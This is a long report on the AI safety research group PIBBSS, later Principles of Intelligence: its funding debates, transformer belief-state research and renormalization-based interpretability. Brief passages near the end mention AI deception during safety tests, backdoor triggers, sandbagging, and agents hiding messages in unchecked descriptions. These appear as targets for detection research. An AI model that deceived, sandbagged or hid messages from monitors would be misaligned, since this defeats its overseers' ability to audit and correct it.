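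The new team presented its plans on Manifund, a website where donors fund and publicly discuss projects. PIBBSS argued that senior theorists often get stuck in alignment because they have never learned to run machine-learning experiments. It planned to pair them with experienced research engineers, who would also teach them to write code that other people could maintain, rerun and scale up. PIBBSS reported that this had significantly improved the quality and speed of Shai's experiments.

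Established academics could also ease the shortage of mentors. Newcomers to an existing research programme need supervision from someone already in it, but a researcher who starts a new programme can soon supervise others. Shai, for example, was about to start mentoring scholars at MATS, a larger training programme.

The proposal compared AI development with the early history of bridges. People first built bridges by trial and error, and many collapsed. It took centuries before civil engineers could calculate how likely a bridge was to fail under a given load. PIBBSS wanted an equally precise science of AI to develop faster.

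It described two routes to systems that are safe by design. Developers could build an AI that can only act in ways they have specified as safe, which is roughly what Ammann went to work on at ARIA. PIBBSS chose the other, bottom-up route, which is to try to understand trained networks well enough to predict what they will do during training and in use.

PIBBSS thought that purely theoretical groups undervalued experiments as a source of new concepts, but it was at least as critical of experimental work. It thought that testing a model's behaviour was not enough without also examining its internals, and that interpretability researchers did too little to try to disprove their own explanations. Such explanations can mislead, as the "Tuesday" latent in Clarke's study did. PIBBSS expected companies to invest heavily in methods of training models to behave well anyway, and worried that researchers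 working on these methods would aim at benchmark scores.

PIBBSS offered donors three possible budgets. The last row of the table shows the number of fellows multiplied by $30,000, which is PIBBSS's estimate of the cost of adding one fellow.

| | Minimum | Main request | Upper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $1.2 million | $3 million | $5.1 million |
| Months of operation | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| Full-time technical staff, on average | 4 | 7 | 8 |
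| Fellows | 10 | 20 | 20 in each of two years |
| Estimated cost of fellows | $300,000 (25%) | $600,000 (20%) | $1.2 million (24%) |

The fellowship also has fixed costs, such as the salary of the person who runs it, so its true share would be higher. Even so, most of each budget was probably for year-round work. But as of January 2025, PIBBSS planned to spend small unrestricted donations on more fellows before adding affiliates or other technical staff.

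The longer posts also cost less per month. PIBBSS put the cost of an affiliate at $50,000 for six months, or about $8,300 a month, compared with $10,000 a month for a fellow. One likely reason is that the fellowship has to fit its retreats and other events into a much shorter period.

A harder question for donors was whether a new science could be developed in time. PIBBSS took seriously the possibility that general superintelligent AI was only 3 to 15 years away, which meant as early as about 2027. It answered that a mature science of AI would help whether capabilities suddenly outpaced safety methods or society gradually handed over control. That is a good reason to want the science, but it doesn't show that a few theorists paired with engineers could develop it within a few years.

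### The dispute over "weird ideas"

Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, gave $25,000 in September 2024, the minimum the project needed on Manifund, so that other donors would have time to consider the proposal. He knew it was a small part of PIBBSS's budget.

Kidd thought the mix of research at MATS, about half basic and half applied, was a better overall strategy for the field. But AI companies and MATS already supported plenty of applied work, so he thought PIBBSS could add more by funding neglected basic research. Much of that research might never prove useful, but it could matter a great deal if alignment turned out to be harder than he expected, for example because AI capabilities suddenly advanced much faster.

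Kidd also valued PIBBSS as a place to train what MATS calls "Connectors", who move between exploratory theory and experiments and sometimes start new fields of research. Most MATS scholars are "Iterators", who mainly run experiments within an existing line of work. Connectors often need years to develop, and few employers seek them, but the successful ones tend to found organisations or research teams. Kidd considered 12 to 24 months the ideal length for such training, while MATS lasted ten weeks with an optional four-month extension.

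The PIBBSS fellowship is also far too short by that standard. Kidd's point about Connectors is therefore a stronger argument for the affiliate programme, which can last a year or more, than for the summer fellowship he was comparing with MATS.

His main reservation was that PIBBSS seemed to be drifting from unusual basic research towards mainstream interpretability. He wanted it to keep supporting "weird ideas". He also asked it to publish how it chose people and projects, since MATS had found selection hard even when applicants were joining established programmes.

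One commenter doubted Kidd's claim that basic research would be useful if alignment proved hard. The commenter argued that AI companies might ignore good work on agent foundations and use easier methods that depend on slow progress in AI. Those methods would probably be good enough if progress were slow, but would fail if it were fast. Kidd responded with situations in which agent foundations would be more useful, and the commenter agreed about two of them, a long slowdown in AI development and a world in which people have to check alignment research done by AI. The second is more persuasive, because someone checking a proposed solution needs to know what a solution would have to achieve.

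Joseph Bloom, Clarke's mentor, defended including a limited amount of interpretability research. He thought PIBBSS was very unlikely to end up doing only that. He wanted 10 to 20% of fellows to do experimental work, with about half of those studying interpretability, or one or two people in a cohort of 20. He also disagreed that such fellows could just go to MATS, since some might not get in, and thought PIBBSS could support unusual ideas in interpretability as well as in other areas.

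Teixeira saw the changes as updates to the founding vision. "Blue sky" research, in the sense of developing new concepts without pressure to find a short-term use for them, was still the centre of PIBBSS's work. Teixeira disagreed with the traditional order of work in agent foundations, which starts with philosophy, turns it into mathematics and only then moves on to engineering.

Another commenter, Adam Scholl, pointed out that Darwin, Carnot and Shannon had hardly relied on quick feedback from the systems of their day, and asked whether PIBBSS would have admitted them. Teixeira thought it would, and that Carnot and Shannon had probably learned a good deal from the industry around them. This seems right, since Carnot wrote about steam engines and Shannon worked for a telephone company. Darwin, whom Teixeira didn't discuss separately, is a harder case. He learned constantly from pigeons,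 barnacles and seeds, but took about 17 years to get from his first sketch of natural selection to *On the Origin of Species*, so a funder that reviewed his work after six months might well have been disappointed.

One of the books Teixeira recommended in reply, Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature*, describes a problem that alignment researchers also face. Early scientists couldn't check a thermometer without knowing the true temperature, and couldn't find the true temperature without a reliable thermometer. They started with crude instruments and ideas, and used each to improve the other. Researchers who want to measure an AI's goals might have to do the same, because they have neither an agreed theory of goals nor a reliable way to detect them.

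Teixeira also said that PIBBSS designed the affiliate programme to take fewer risks than the fellowship. Its choices more closely followed the tastes of Teixeira and the horizon-scanning team. The fellowship had a selection committee and mentors who made the final decisions, and Teixeira didn't want it limited to one person's preferences. Teixeira also thought PIBBSS might have more reason to host pure theory now that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long a centre of agent foundations, had changed direction.

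This partly supports Kidd's concern. As PIBBSS spends more on affiliates and staff, the research it supports depends more on the judgement of a few people. Keeping a fellowship in which outside mentors decide is a sensible way to limit this dependence, provided the mentors have varied interests.

Clem von Stengel, who ran the 2024 fellowship, was the most enthusiastic about basic research and thought it would be valuable even without an explosion in AI capabilities. But von Stengel strongly agreed with Kidd that PIBBSS should be more open about selection, and said it didn't do this very well. Von Stengel also thought that people outside AI safety should be able to comment, and that the lack of a venue devoted mainly to this kind of basic research was holding back such exchanges.

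Nešić replied that board members, alumni, mentors and other people who knew PIBBSS well judged the fellowship applications. PIBBSS chose affiliates mainly on their record of excellent research. Because it had few places for them, it relied on personal recommendations and small public rounds. Finding good people through recommendations takes little effort, but it favours researchers whom someone in the network already knows, which is a drawback for an organisation that exists to recruit outsiders. Horizon scanning could help if the scouts looked well beyond their own contacts.

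### A new name, and a fellowship that continued

PIBBSS announced in April 2024 that it would probably change its name soon, "to better reflect the evolving scope and nature of our vision". It seems to have done so in 2025. It still called itself PIBBSS in its proposal to donors that January, but according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS)*, it was called Principles of Intelligence when it received a grant in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. The grant was for about $1 million, nearly all of it in a portion that included a pledge to match other donations. By January 2026 PrincInt described itself as "formerly PIBBSS".

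PIBBSS doesn't appear to have explained why it chose those words. They leave out the biological and social systems where the founders first looked for ideas, which makes sense for an organisation that had begun employing mathematicians and physicists to study neural networks.

The fellowship kept running under its old name, with two cohorts planned for 2026, and the affiliate programme continued. In early 2026 PrincInt offered affiliates $6,000 to $10,000 a month for 6 to 12 months. It also advertised a six-week residency in applied mathematics, run with a group called Iliad. The two-year posts at the Fields Institute pay C$70,000 to C$90,000 a year.

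## What came of the computational mechanics work?

Adam Shai's study of how transformers represent uncertainty is the best-known research from the affiliate programme, which PIBBSS created for work that takes longer than a summer. PIBBSS told donors that Shai's write-up was the most upvoted research post of 2024 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much alignment research first appears. The work led to a new research organisation, Simplex. Other researchers have since looked for the same kind of representation in models trained on ordinary text, with mixed results.

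### A neuroscientist and a physicist

Shai had spent about a decade in neuroscience and was training rats at Stanford to study how expectations affect the visual cortex. About a week after ChatGPT came out, he was chatting with it while running experiments. He had assumed that intelligent behaviour needed features of real brains such as feedback loops and elaborately branching neurons, but ChatGPT had neither. He told Filan (2024), in *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, that this was "emotionally a little difficult".

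Paul Riechers had a doctorate in theoretical physics from the University of California, Davis, where he worked with Jim Crutchfield, the leading figure in computational mechanics. The theory grew out of the study of chaos and deals with how well an observer can predict a process and what the observer must remember to predict it. People in Crutchfield's group had discussed neural networks as early as 2016 and dismissed them as unprincipled.

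Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who later joined PIBBSS's board, brought Shai and Riechers together. He had met Shai at an event, and he wrote to Riechers unprompted to say that computational mechanics was the answer to AI safety. Riechers thought he sounded crazy. Both scientists also objected that computational mechanics describes a state that changes over time, whereas information in a transformer passes through the layers in one direction, with no loop. They changed their minds when they considered how the network's activity changes from one word of a text to the next. In 2023 they began working on this with Gietelink Oldenziel and Sarah Marzen, who had already published on computational mechanics.

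The idea and the team came before the affiliateship. A Lightspeed Grant paid for the first work, and PIBBSS then gave Shai a salary, research management and engineering help. Lucas Teixeira, who managed the affiliates, became a co-author, and Guillaume Corlouer commented on the draft. PIBBSS also held a five-day workshop on the physics of information and AI safety in March 2024. Riechers learned the machine-learning side at MATS, and gave up a position that would have led to a tenured job in Spain. PIBBSS can reasonably claim to have sped up the project and helped two academics leave safe careers for it, but it shares the credit with at least two other programmes.

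### An observer's beliefs about hidden states

Suppose a machine prints a string of letters, and the letters depend on an internal state that nobody can see. Mathematicians call this a hidden Markov model. The one Shai and his colleagues used most, called Mess3, has three states and three letters:

1. At each step the machine stays in its state with probability 90%, or moves to each of the other two with probability 5%.
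2. It then prints a letter. State 1 usually prints A, state 2 usually prints B and state 3 usually prints C. The usual letter has a probability of 85%, and each of the others 7.5%.

An observer who knows these rules but sees only the letters can't be sure of the state. The best the observer can do is to give each state a probability and revise the probabilities after every letter. These three probabilities are the observer's belief state, written η. The rule for revising them is Bayes' theorem:

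η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ ÷ (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

Here x is the letter that appeared and η′ is the new belief. T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table with a row for each state the machine might have been in and a column for each state it might be in now. Each entry is the probability of moving from the row's state to the column's state and printing x. The symbol **1** is a column of ones, so dividing by the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

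For Mess3, the observer first allows for a possible move between states, then multiplies each state's probability by how likely that state was to print the letter. The table shows this calculation for an A followed by a B, starting from no information.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| After a possible move | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
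| Multiplied by the chance of printing A | 0.283 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| **Belief after A** | **0.850** | **0.075** | **0.075** |
| After a possible move | 0.773 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Multiplied by the chance of printing B | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.009 |
| **Belief after A, then B** | **0.355** | **0.593** | **0.052** |

After the B, state 2 is the best guess, but state 1 still has a probability of 36%, because the machine seldom changes state and may have produced the B while still in state 1. If the letters had come in the opposite order, the probabilities of states 1 and 2 would be swapped.

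According to computational mechanics, the observer needs to keep only this belief. Two strings of letters that lead to the same belief also lead to the same predictions about everything that follows, so the observer can forget which one it saw.

### Why the beliefs form a fractal

Since the three probabilities add up to 1, each belief can be plotted as a point in a triangle. A corner means certainty about one state, and at the centre all three states are equally likely.

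Each letter moves every point of the triangle according to a fixed rule. An A shrinks the whole triangle into a smaller one near the corner for state 1. Even an observer who had been certain of state 2 would give state 1 a probability of 37% after seeing an A. B and C do the same at the other two corners. After one letter, then, every possible belief lies in one of three smaller triangles, and there is a gap in the middle where no state reaches 37%. The next letter shrinks this entire pattern, including the gap, into each corner. Every further letter does so again, which produces similar structure at smaller and smaller scales. (The small triangles overlap slightly at the sides, so the result is less tidy than the fractals in textbooks.)

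Three states are enough to generate the letters, but an observer can reach infinitely many different beliefs about which state the process is in. Predicting a process can therefore take much more memory than generating it.

### The 2024 experiment

Shai announced the results in April 2024 in the post *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) expanded the post into a paper with the same title, which appeared at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

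They trained a small transformer with four layers to predict the next letter of Mess3 strings. It saw only letters, and nothing in its training mentioned states or beliefs. At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, that every layer reads and adds to. This one had 64 numbers. The researchers recorded them after the last layer for all possible inputs of up to ten letters, and calculated the belief that an ideal observer would hold after each input. They then used ordinary linear regression to look for a fixed matrix W and vector c such that

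b ≈ W a + c

where a is the list of 64 numbers and b is the three probabilities. The fit was very close. When they plotted the estimated beliefs, the predicted fractal appeared, with an average squared error of about 0.0004. That is a typical miss of about 0.02, on a scale where certainty is 1.

With 64 numbers to combine, one might worry that regression could draw a fractal from anything. The researchers ran several checks:

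- When they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%, the error was about the same.
- When they kept the fractal but shuffled which input went with which point, the regression sent everything to the centre of the triangle.
- Early in training the pattern was blurred, and it sharpened as the network's predictions improved.

However, Mess3 can't show that the network represents more than it needs to predict the next letter. Each state favours a different letter, so the probabilities that the next letter is A, B or C determine the belief. The fractal is also a plot of the network's next-letter predictions, slightly rearranged.

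The evidence for the stronger claim comes from a second process. It generates two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and then repeats. Suppose an observer knows where a group of three starts and has just seen its first bit. Whether that bit is 0 or 1, the second and third bits are each equally likely to be 0 or 1. But they will match if the first bit is 0 and differ if it is 1. The two cases therefore give the same prediction for the next bit but different predictions for the next two bits together.

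Shai and colleagues found that the network trained on this process represented such differences. An observer who starts without knowing where the groups begin can reach 36 different beliefs. The distances between these beliefs closely matched the distances between their representations in the network (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match). The distances between next-bit predictions matched much less well (R² = 0.31). The researchers could find the beliefs only by combining the activations of all the layers. The last layer, which produces the next-bit prediction, had lost much of the extra information. Shai later wrote that he should have included this experiment in the original post.

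The theory made this result plausible but did not guarantee it. A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and keeps only its current state, so to predict perfectly it has to retain everything relevant to the future. A transformer can instead look back at earlier tokens. Soon after the post came out, PIBBSS, Simplex and another group, Apart, held a hackathon on computational mechanics. One entrant set a transformer's parameters by hand so that it solved the three-bit task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Training evidently tends to find the linear solution even though another exists.

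These results did not show what happens in a large language model. The processes had three to five states and two or three symbols, while language models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens, and nobody knows the hidden states of English, if it has any in a useful sense. A full set of beliefs about language would also need far more dimensions than a residual stream has. The experiments did not test whether the network used the beliefs it represented, or whether it calculated them by anything like the updating formula.

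### Simplex and its papers of 2025

Shai and Riechers received seed funding for Simplex just before the post appeared. The Astera Institute, which funds scientific research, has since become Simplex's main known supporter. Astera's *AI safety* describes Simplex as the institute's largest effort to make AI safer through a better understanding of intelligence. By around the end of 2025, Simplex had about ten people.

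In a progress report from July 2025, Simplex described three new papers. One dealt with how a transformer could update beliefs at all. Bayesian updating goes step by step, and the effect of each letter depends on the belief before it. The attention part of a transformer looks at all the earlier letters at once and adds up their contributions, so it can take account of "an A three places back" but not of how that A changed the meaning of the B after it. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, in *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out the best that a sum of this kind could do. It gives a different fractal, related to the correct one. They found this second fractal in the network at the predicted place, after the first attention step. The rest of the layer then brought the activations closer to the true beliefs. The match wasn't perfect,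 but this is a more demanding test than the original one, because the researchers predicted a mistake and where it would occur. (One of them was Daniel Filan, who had interviewed Shai and Riechers the year before.)

Another paper concerned in-context learning, which Jan Bauer had studied as a fellow. Simplex argued that in-context learning follows from training on a mixture of sources, since the model has to infer both which source it is reading and that source's current state. For example, suppose a network has trained on tosses of 29 coins, whose chances of heads are 1/30, 2/30 and so on up to 29/30, and is then shown tosses of the fair coin. Before the first toss, it should predict heads with probability 50%, which is correct. If the first toss is heads, coins that favour heads become more likely, and the prediction should rise to about 66%. The expected error rises from 1 bit to about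 1.07 bits, and falls only as evidence builds up. Simplex saw this temporary rise in error in trained networks. How a model handles one task can thus depend on which other tasks were in its training data.

The third paper reports that neural networks use "quantum and post-quantum representations". These terms describe the mathematics of the networks' beliefs. The networks run on ordinary computers, with nothing physically quantum happening inside them. Describing some processes would take infinitely many ordinary hidden states, but only a few dimensions if the states can overlap, as those of a quantum bit do. Both transformers and recurrent networks trained on such processes learned the compact description.

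### Many small beliefs instead of one large one

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) proposed that a network can use fewer dimensions by treating the world as separate parts. They ran five processes side by side, each with three hidden states, and merged their outputs into single tokens, so that nothing in the data showed there were five processes. A joint belief about all five takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while a separate two-dimensional belief about each takes only 2 × 5 = 10 in total.

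The trained network used about ten. Larger networks with plenty of room for the joint version gave similar results. When the researchers made the processes depend on one another, so that separate beliefs lost some information, networks still began with the separate version and added dimensions only gradually. This could help explain how language models fit so much into their activations, and it gives interpretability researchers a reason to expect separable parts. But in these processes, as in Mess3, each belief corresponds exactly to a prediction about the next output, so the experiment doesn't add to the evidence from the three-bit process that networks represent information about later outputs. Shai has said that Simplex assigns people to attack its own theory, and that they test the distinction between beliefs and next-output predictions, among other things.

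The strongest evidence that networks use their beliefs came in November 2026 from a group that includes Fernando Rosas, a complex-systems researcher who joined PIBBSS as an affiliate. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the behaviour of two simple agents that respond to each other. The network kept a separate belief about each agent, and a linear map recovered both with an R² of at least 0.992. When the researchers replaced the belief about one agent with the belief that a different history would have produced, the network's predictions closed about 98% of the gap between no effect and the ideal answer. This did not work for every process they tried. Separate beliefs could also become inadequate when the researchers grouped several outputs so that they looked the same.

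In 2024 Filan pointed out that computational mechanics seemed to be about observing a process, while the main worry about AI is that it acts. Riechers answered that there was some early work on systems with both inputs and outputs, but that Simplex had no time to pursue it. Ehrlich and colleagues build on that early work, but their transformer only observes the two agents, so nobody has yet applied the method to a model whose own actions change its next inputs.

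### Tests on natural text

Researchers have no correct beliefs to compare with a pretrained language model's activations, so Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched only for the shape in Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with about nine billion parameters. Levinson grouped the latents of a sparse autoencoder and found 13 groups whose activity seemed to fill a triangle or a pyramid. Simplex supported the work with a scholarship and computing time.

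This shape can arise by accident when several latents cover different situations. But if a group represents a belief, the exact position in the triangle should predict the model's next token better than any single latent can. Five of the 13 groups passed at least one version of this test, and none of the three random groups did.

Levinson also tried steering the model from one corner to another to see whether its text changed accordingly. The highest steering score, 0.42, went to a group whose corners seemed to correspond to writing in the first, second and third person, but a random group scored 0.36. The promising group was also the only one to do well on both tests, but the other four that had passed the prediction test didn't qualify for the steering test, which required corners whose meaning another model could recognise. It beat its best latent only near the corners, and did worse in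 the middle of the triangle, where a real mixture of beliefs ought to matter most. Levinson reasonably calls the findings preliminary.

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, took the opposite approach and put a known hidden state into realistic text. Jerpelea objected that in the earlier experiments the hidden process dictated the whole toy language, so success there didn't show that a network would do the same amid everything else that affects real writing. The new experiment had four steps:

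1. A language model wrote 400,000 short texts while Jerpelea pushed its activations slightly in one of eight directions.
2. The eight directions formed a ring. At each token the direction stayed the same with probability 95%, or moved to one of its two neighbours.
3. A new transformer with 110 million parameters trained on the texts, without any information about the directions.
4. Jerpelea compared its activations with the beliefs of an ideal observer who knew how the texts were made.

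A linear map recovered the beliefs with an R² of 0.49. The network's most probable direction was correct 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer. A control network, trained on texts whose direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached an R² of 0.41. Most of the fit therefore comes from recognising the current direction by its effect on the words, and only about 0.08 from knowing which direction is likely to come next. The two networks did equally well on the part of each text before the first change of direction, where knowing the ring can't help, so the small difference is probably real. The network had also arranged the eight directions in the right order, since the true order fitted its activations best out of the 2,520 possible orders around a ring.

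Other groups have begun to study beliefs in pretrained models directly. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Jerpelea, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) gave a language model numbers drawn from a bell curve and found that the model tracked their mean and spread, and adapted when these changed. Together, the experiments make it likely that language models keep some beliefs of this kind. They don't yet show that such beliefs account for much of what a large model does.

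### What it might do for AI safety

Shai's most concrete suggestion in 2024 was to use these processes as a benchmark. Interpretability researchers often can't tell whether a tool has found what a network represents, because nobody knows the right answer. For a network trained on a known process, the theory supplies one. Levinson did this, testing the search method on a small network trained on five merged processes before applying it to Gemma. The method found all five, with an average R² of 0.61. This use is modest, but it doesn't depend on whether the theory explains large models.

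Riechers's larger hopes for this work are further from being realized. In an interview with Mahalingam (2025), in *Understanding intelligence*, he said that AI systems increasingly show signs of deception, especially during safety tests, and that people are largely blind to a system's intentions unless they understand the geometry of its activations. But a belief about a text's state is very different from an intention, and none of these experiments tried to detect deception. Riechers also hopes that a shared science would help experts who disagree about the danger of advanced AI settle some of their differences. He has pointed out that such a science might show that things will go badly, and he thinks people should know if that is the case.

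A reader of the July 2025 report asked whether such basic research might make AI more capable rather than safer. It could do both, since someone who knows how networks compress their beliefs might design networks that do it better. Shai has called the research programme "a bet" that could fail to be useful at scale, in which case it wouldn't have done much for capabilities either.

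## What research does the organisation now run itself?

Adam Shai's project came to PIBBSS with its idea and team largely in place. In 2025 PIBBSS tried to start a research programme of its own through horizon scanning, its search of other sciences for useful ideas. The staff pick a research community outside AI safety, write up its most useful ideas for an AI safety audience, refine the topic with comments from both groups, then assemble a mixed team to work on it. They call the topic an "opportunity space", a phrase they borrowed from ARIA, the British agency that Nora Ammann had joined.

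The first large research programme was on renormalization, a method from physics for describing a system at coarser scales while keeping the features that matter at those scales. Lauren Greenspan, Dmitry Vaintrob and Lucas Teixeira developed it, and PIBBSS invited proposals, due by 27 April 2025. PIBBSS told applicants it would be very excited if one of them founded an organisation, as the computational mechanics affiliates had done with Simplex.

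### Removing every second spin

Physicists often explain renormalization with the Ising chain, a simple model of a magnet. It is a row of spins, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1), and neighbours tend to agree. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to

exp(K s₁s₂ + K s₂s₃ + K s₃s₄ + …)

where s₁ is the value of spin 1, and so on. The coupling K sets how strongly neighbours influence each other. At K = 1, they agree 88% of the time.

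Now suppose that only the odd-numbered spins are of interest. Spin 2 can be up or down, so we add the two cases together:

exp(K(s₁ + s₃)) + exp(−K(s₁ + s₃))

This comes to 2 cosh 2K if spins 1 and 3 agree, and to 2 if they differ. A direct coupling K′ between spins 1 and 3 would favour agreement by a factor of exp(2K′), so it has the same effect as the missing spin if exp(2K′) = cosh 2K. The new coupling is therefore

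K′ = ½ ln(cosh 2K)

For K = 1, K′ is about 0.66. The shorter chain has the same form as the original and gives exactly the same predictions for the remaining spins, so we can repeat the step. The last column of the table shows what happens to a weak magnetic field that pushes every spin upwards.

| Distance between remaining spins | Coupling | Chance that neighbours agree, without a field | Effective field |
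|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 88.1% | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.662 | 79.0% | 0.020 |
| 4 | 0.350 | 66.8% | 0.037 |
| 8 | 0.114 | 55.7% | 0.059 |
| 16 | 0.013 | 50.6% | 0.072 |
| 32 | 0.0002 | 50.0% | 0.074 |

The coupling shrinks towards zero, but the field grows more than sevenfold, because each spin we remove also tended to point up and pulled its neighbours the same way. Physicists call quantities that grow like this "relevant" and those that shrink "irrelevant". A description of the chain at long distances therefore needs the field but not the coupling.

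Most systems are less simple. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) notes that removing spins from a two-dimensional grid in this naive way produces direct couplings between distant spins. Physicists can drop those couplings to keep the description simple, but then it is no longer exact.

### What counts as detail in a neural network

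In its outline of the opportunity space, PIBBSS proposed treating a network's data, activations and training as three statistical systems. The table gives a possible scale for each, drawing on the later paper by Greenspan and colleagues.

| | System | Possible scale | Detail to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The process that generates the examples | How finely it divides examples into groups | Distinctions that don't affect the answer |
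| Activations | The network's internal activity across many inputs | The number of features used to summarise it | Activity that barely affects the output |
| Training | The networks that training could produce from random starting points | How quickly a network learns each pattern | Patterns too weak for it to have learned |

These scales are only candidates. Distance between spins is an obvious scale for a magnet, but a neuron in a neural network usually connects to every neuron in the next layer, so it has no obvious neighbours. Greenspan and colleagues treat finding the right scale as part of the research, and expect it to be some combination of quantities people can already measure.

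PIBBSS researchers distinguish implicit renormalization, the coarse-graining a network does by itself, from explicit renormalization, which researchers do to interpret the network. Their clearest example of the implicit kind is diffusion image generators. Training adds noise to pictures in stages, which destroys fine textures before overall shapes, and the network learns to reverse each stage. Sparse autoencoders resemble the explicit kind, because a larger one may split a latent for "scientist" into separate latents for Einstein and Turing. PIBBSS compared sparse autoencoders to the first version of renormalization, which physicists invented as an ad hoc way to remove infinities from their calculations and only later turned into a theory.

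The hope is to establish a guarantee called separation of scales. Under this guarantee, as long as a network's coarse features stayed the same, changes to the discarded details would not alter a chosen behaviour by more than a stated amount. Auditors could then rule out dangerous behaviour hidden in details they hadn't examined.

Backdoors are a hard test for this idea. Suppose someone has trained a model to misbehave whenever it reads a certain rare word. The feature for that word is inactive in almost all text, so a method that ranks features by their average activity would discard it, although it matters more than any other. A useful guarantee therefore has to rank features by the most harm they could do. Greenspan and colleagues eventually want guarantees this strong, but they think researchers can reasonably achieve only a probabilistic one.

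### The call for collaborators

PIBBSS opened two programmes in 2025 and sketched two more for later:

- Model organisms of implicit renormalization. Researchers would build small networks for which the correct coarse description is known, and use them to compare different notions of scale.
- Explicit renormalization techniques. Researchers would develop ways to find features without labelled examples, and try to do better than sparse autoencoders.
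- Principled safety (later). This would ask whether something as complex as deception separates from finer features at some scale.
- Field theory "in the wild" (later). This would look for renormalization in large AI systems that people already use.

Affiliates could earn $5,000 to $10,000 a month for a few months to a year. They would meet Greenspan and Vaintrob at least weekly. PIBBSS wanted both physicists willing to work on AI safety and safety researchers with strong machine-learning skills. It said it would reject proposals that put progress in physics ahead of safety.

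Readers of the programme's roadmap raised several objections, and one doubted that the idea would work out. In the discussion, the researchers accepted that coarse-graining loses information and can't be reversed, but said they weren't trying to reverse it. They also agreed that attention, which lets distant words affect each other directly, rules out a theory in which only neighbouring words interact. They thought these long-range effects would require a different type of renormalization but not prevent it.

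Another reader thought the framework had the direction wrong. It described training as a move from a coarse description to a finer one, whereas the reader thought networks generalise by throwing detail away. The authors replied that both happen. Training adds structure, and a trained network can discard irrelevant detail as an input passes through its layers. This is a reasonable answer, but if the same network can move in either direction, the theory predicts little until someone specifies the scale.

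A third reader wondered whether, if a network had several valid coarse descriptions, AI agents could hide messages in one that nobody was checking. The authors liked the suggestion of checking many descriptions at once but weren't sure anyone could list them all.

### From affiliates to a research division

PIBBSS hired a group of affiliates to try out possible directions, and several of them now help lead an internal research division called PIRAMID. *Introducing PIRAMID* (Principles of Intelligence, 2026) describes the division's tools as those of statistical physics, which is broader than renormalization. The division's long-term aim is "ambitious" interpretability, meaning a complete account of how a network works. The organisation doesn't think this is sufficient or strictly necessary for alignment, but regards it as a good proxy for the transparency that alignment would need.

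Vaintrob leads a learning theory team that predicts what structure a network will learn. Andrew Mack leads a team that builds interpretability tools to find that structure. Aryeh Brill leads a team on data models, which makes artificial datasets with known structure to test both the predictions and the tools. Within a year, PIRAMID wants to have a public benchmark based on such datasets, as well as tools that help with practical problems such as detecting backdoors and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

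### A theorem about ignoring detail

Theorists often study networks with infinitely many neurons in each layer, because the random differences between neurons then average out. But an infinite network might be able to learn things that no realistic one could. In *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, Vaintrob and Hänni (2026) proved that this doesn't happen in mean-field networks, an important kind of infinite network whose neurons can still adapt to the data.

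Their measure of a task's difficulty is its reduced entropy:

s = −(1/N) log P(error ≤ ε), as N goes to infinity

Here N is the number of neurons in each layer, and P is the probability that a network with random parameters does the task with an error of at most ε. For instance, if very wide networks succeed with a probability of about e^(−2N), s is 2.

The tasks take a string of d bits and return a number. A quantity is polynomial in d if it grows no faster than some fixed power of d. For 100 bits, d³ is a million, while 2ᵈ is about 10³⁰, which is hopeless. Vaintrob and Hänni proved that, for networks of a fixed depth, the following are equivalent:

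- An infinitely wide network can learn the task from a polynomial number of examples.
- A network of polynomial width can learn it from a polynomial number of examples.
- Some network of polynomial width can do the task with very little error.
- The task's reduced entropy is polynomial.

An older kind of infinite network, in which the neurons hardly change during training, fails this test. It needs more than a polynomial number of examples to learn to tell whether certain bits contain an even number of ones, even though a small network can compute the answer.

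The proof comes closer to separation of scales than anything else the team has published. It divides the neurons' activity into a few "active" directions shaped by the data and many "lazy" ones that remain close to random. Vaintrob and Hänni reproduce the active part with a modest sample of the neurons and replace the lazy part with fresh random noise. They show that the output barely changes, even on the worst-case input.

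However, the theorem is about an idealised Bayesian learner, and Vaintrob and Hänni don't claim that ordinary training finds the same solutions. Guillaume Corlouer's experiments as a fellow showed why it might not, since stochastic gradient descent got stuck where a Bayesian learner would not.

### Finding features from gradients

Jennifer Lin, whose work PIBBSS helped to fund, looked for features in the way a network's output responds to small changes in its parameters. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, used a quantity called the empirical neural tangent kernel. For a network with a single output f, it is

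K(x₁, x₂) = Σ (∂f(x₁)/∂w)(∂f(x₂)/∂w)

summed over every parameter w. It is large if changing the parameters to raise the output for example x₁ also raises it for x₂, so it measures which examples the network treats as alike when it learns. Lin calculated it for every pair of examples in a dataset and extracted the strongest patterns, its top eigenvectors. The theory behind the kernel is exact only for networks that hardly change during training. Lin was guessing that it would be useful for others too.

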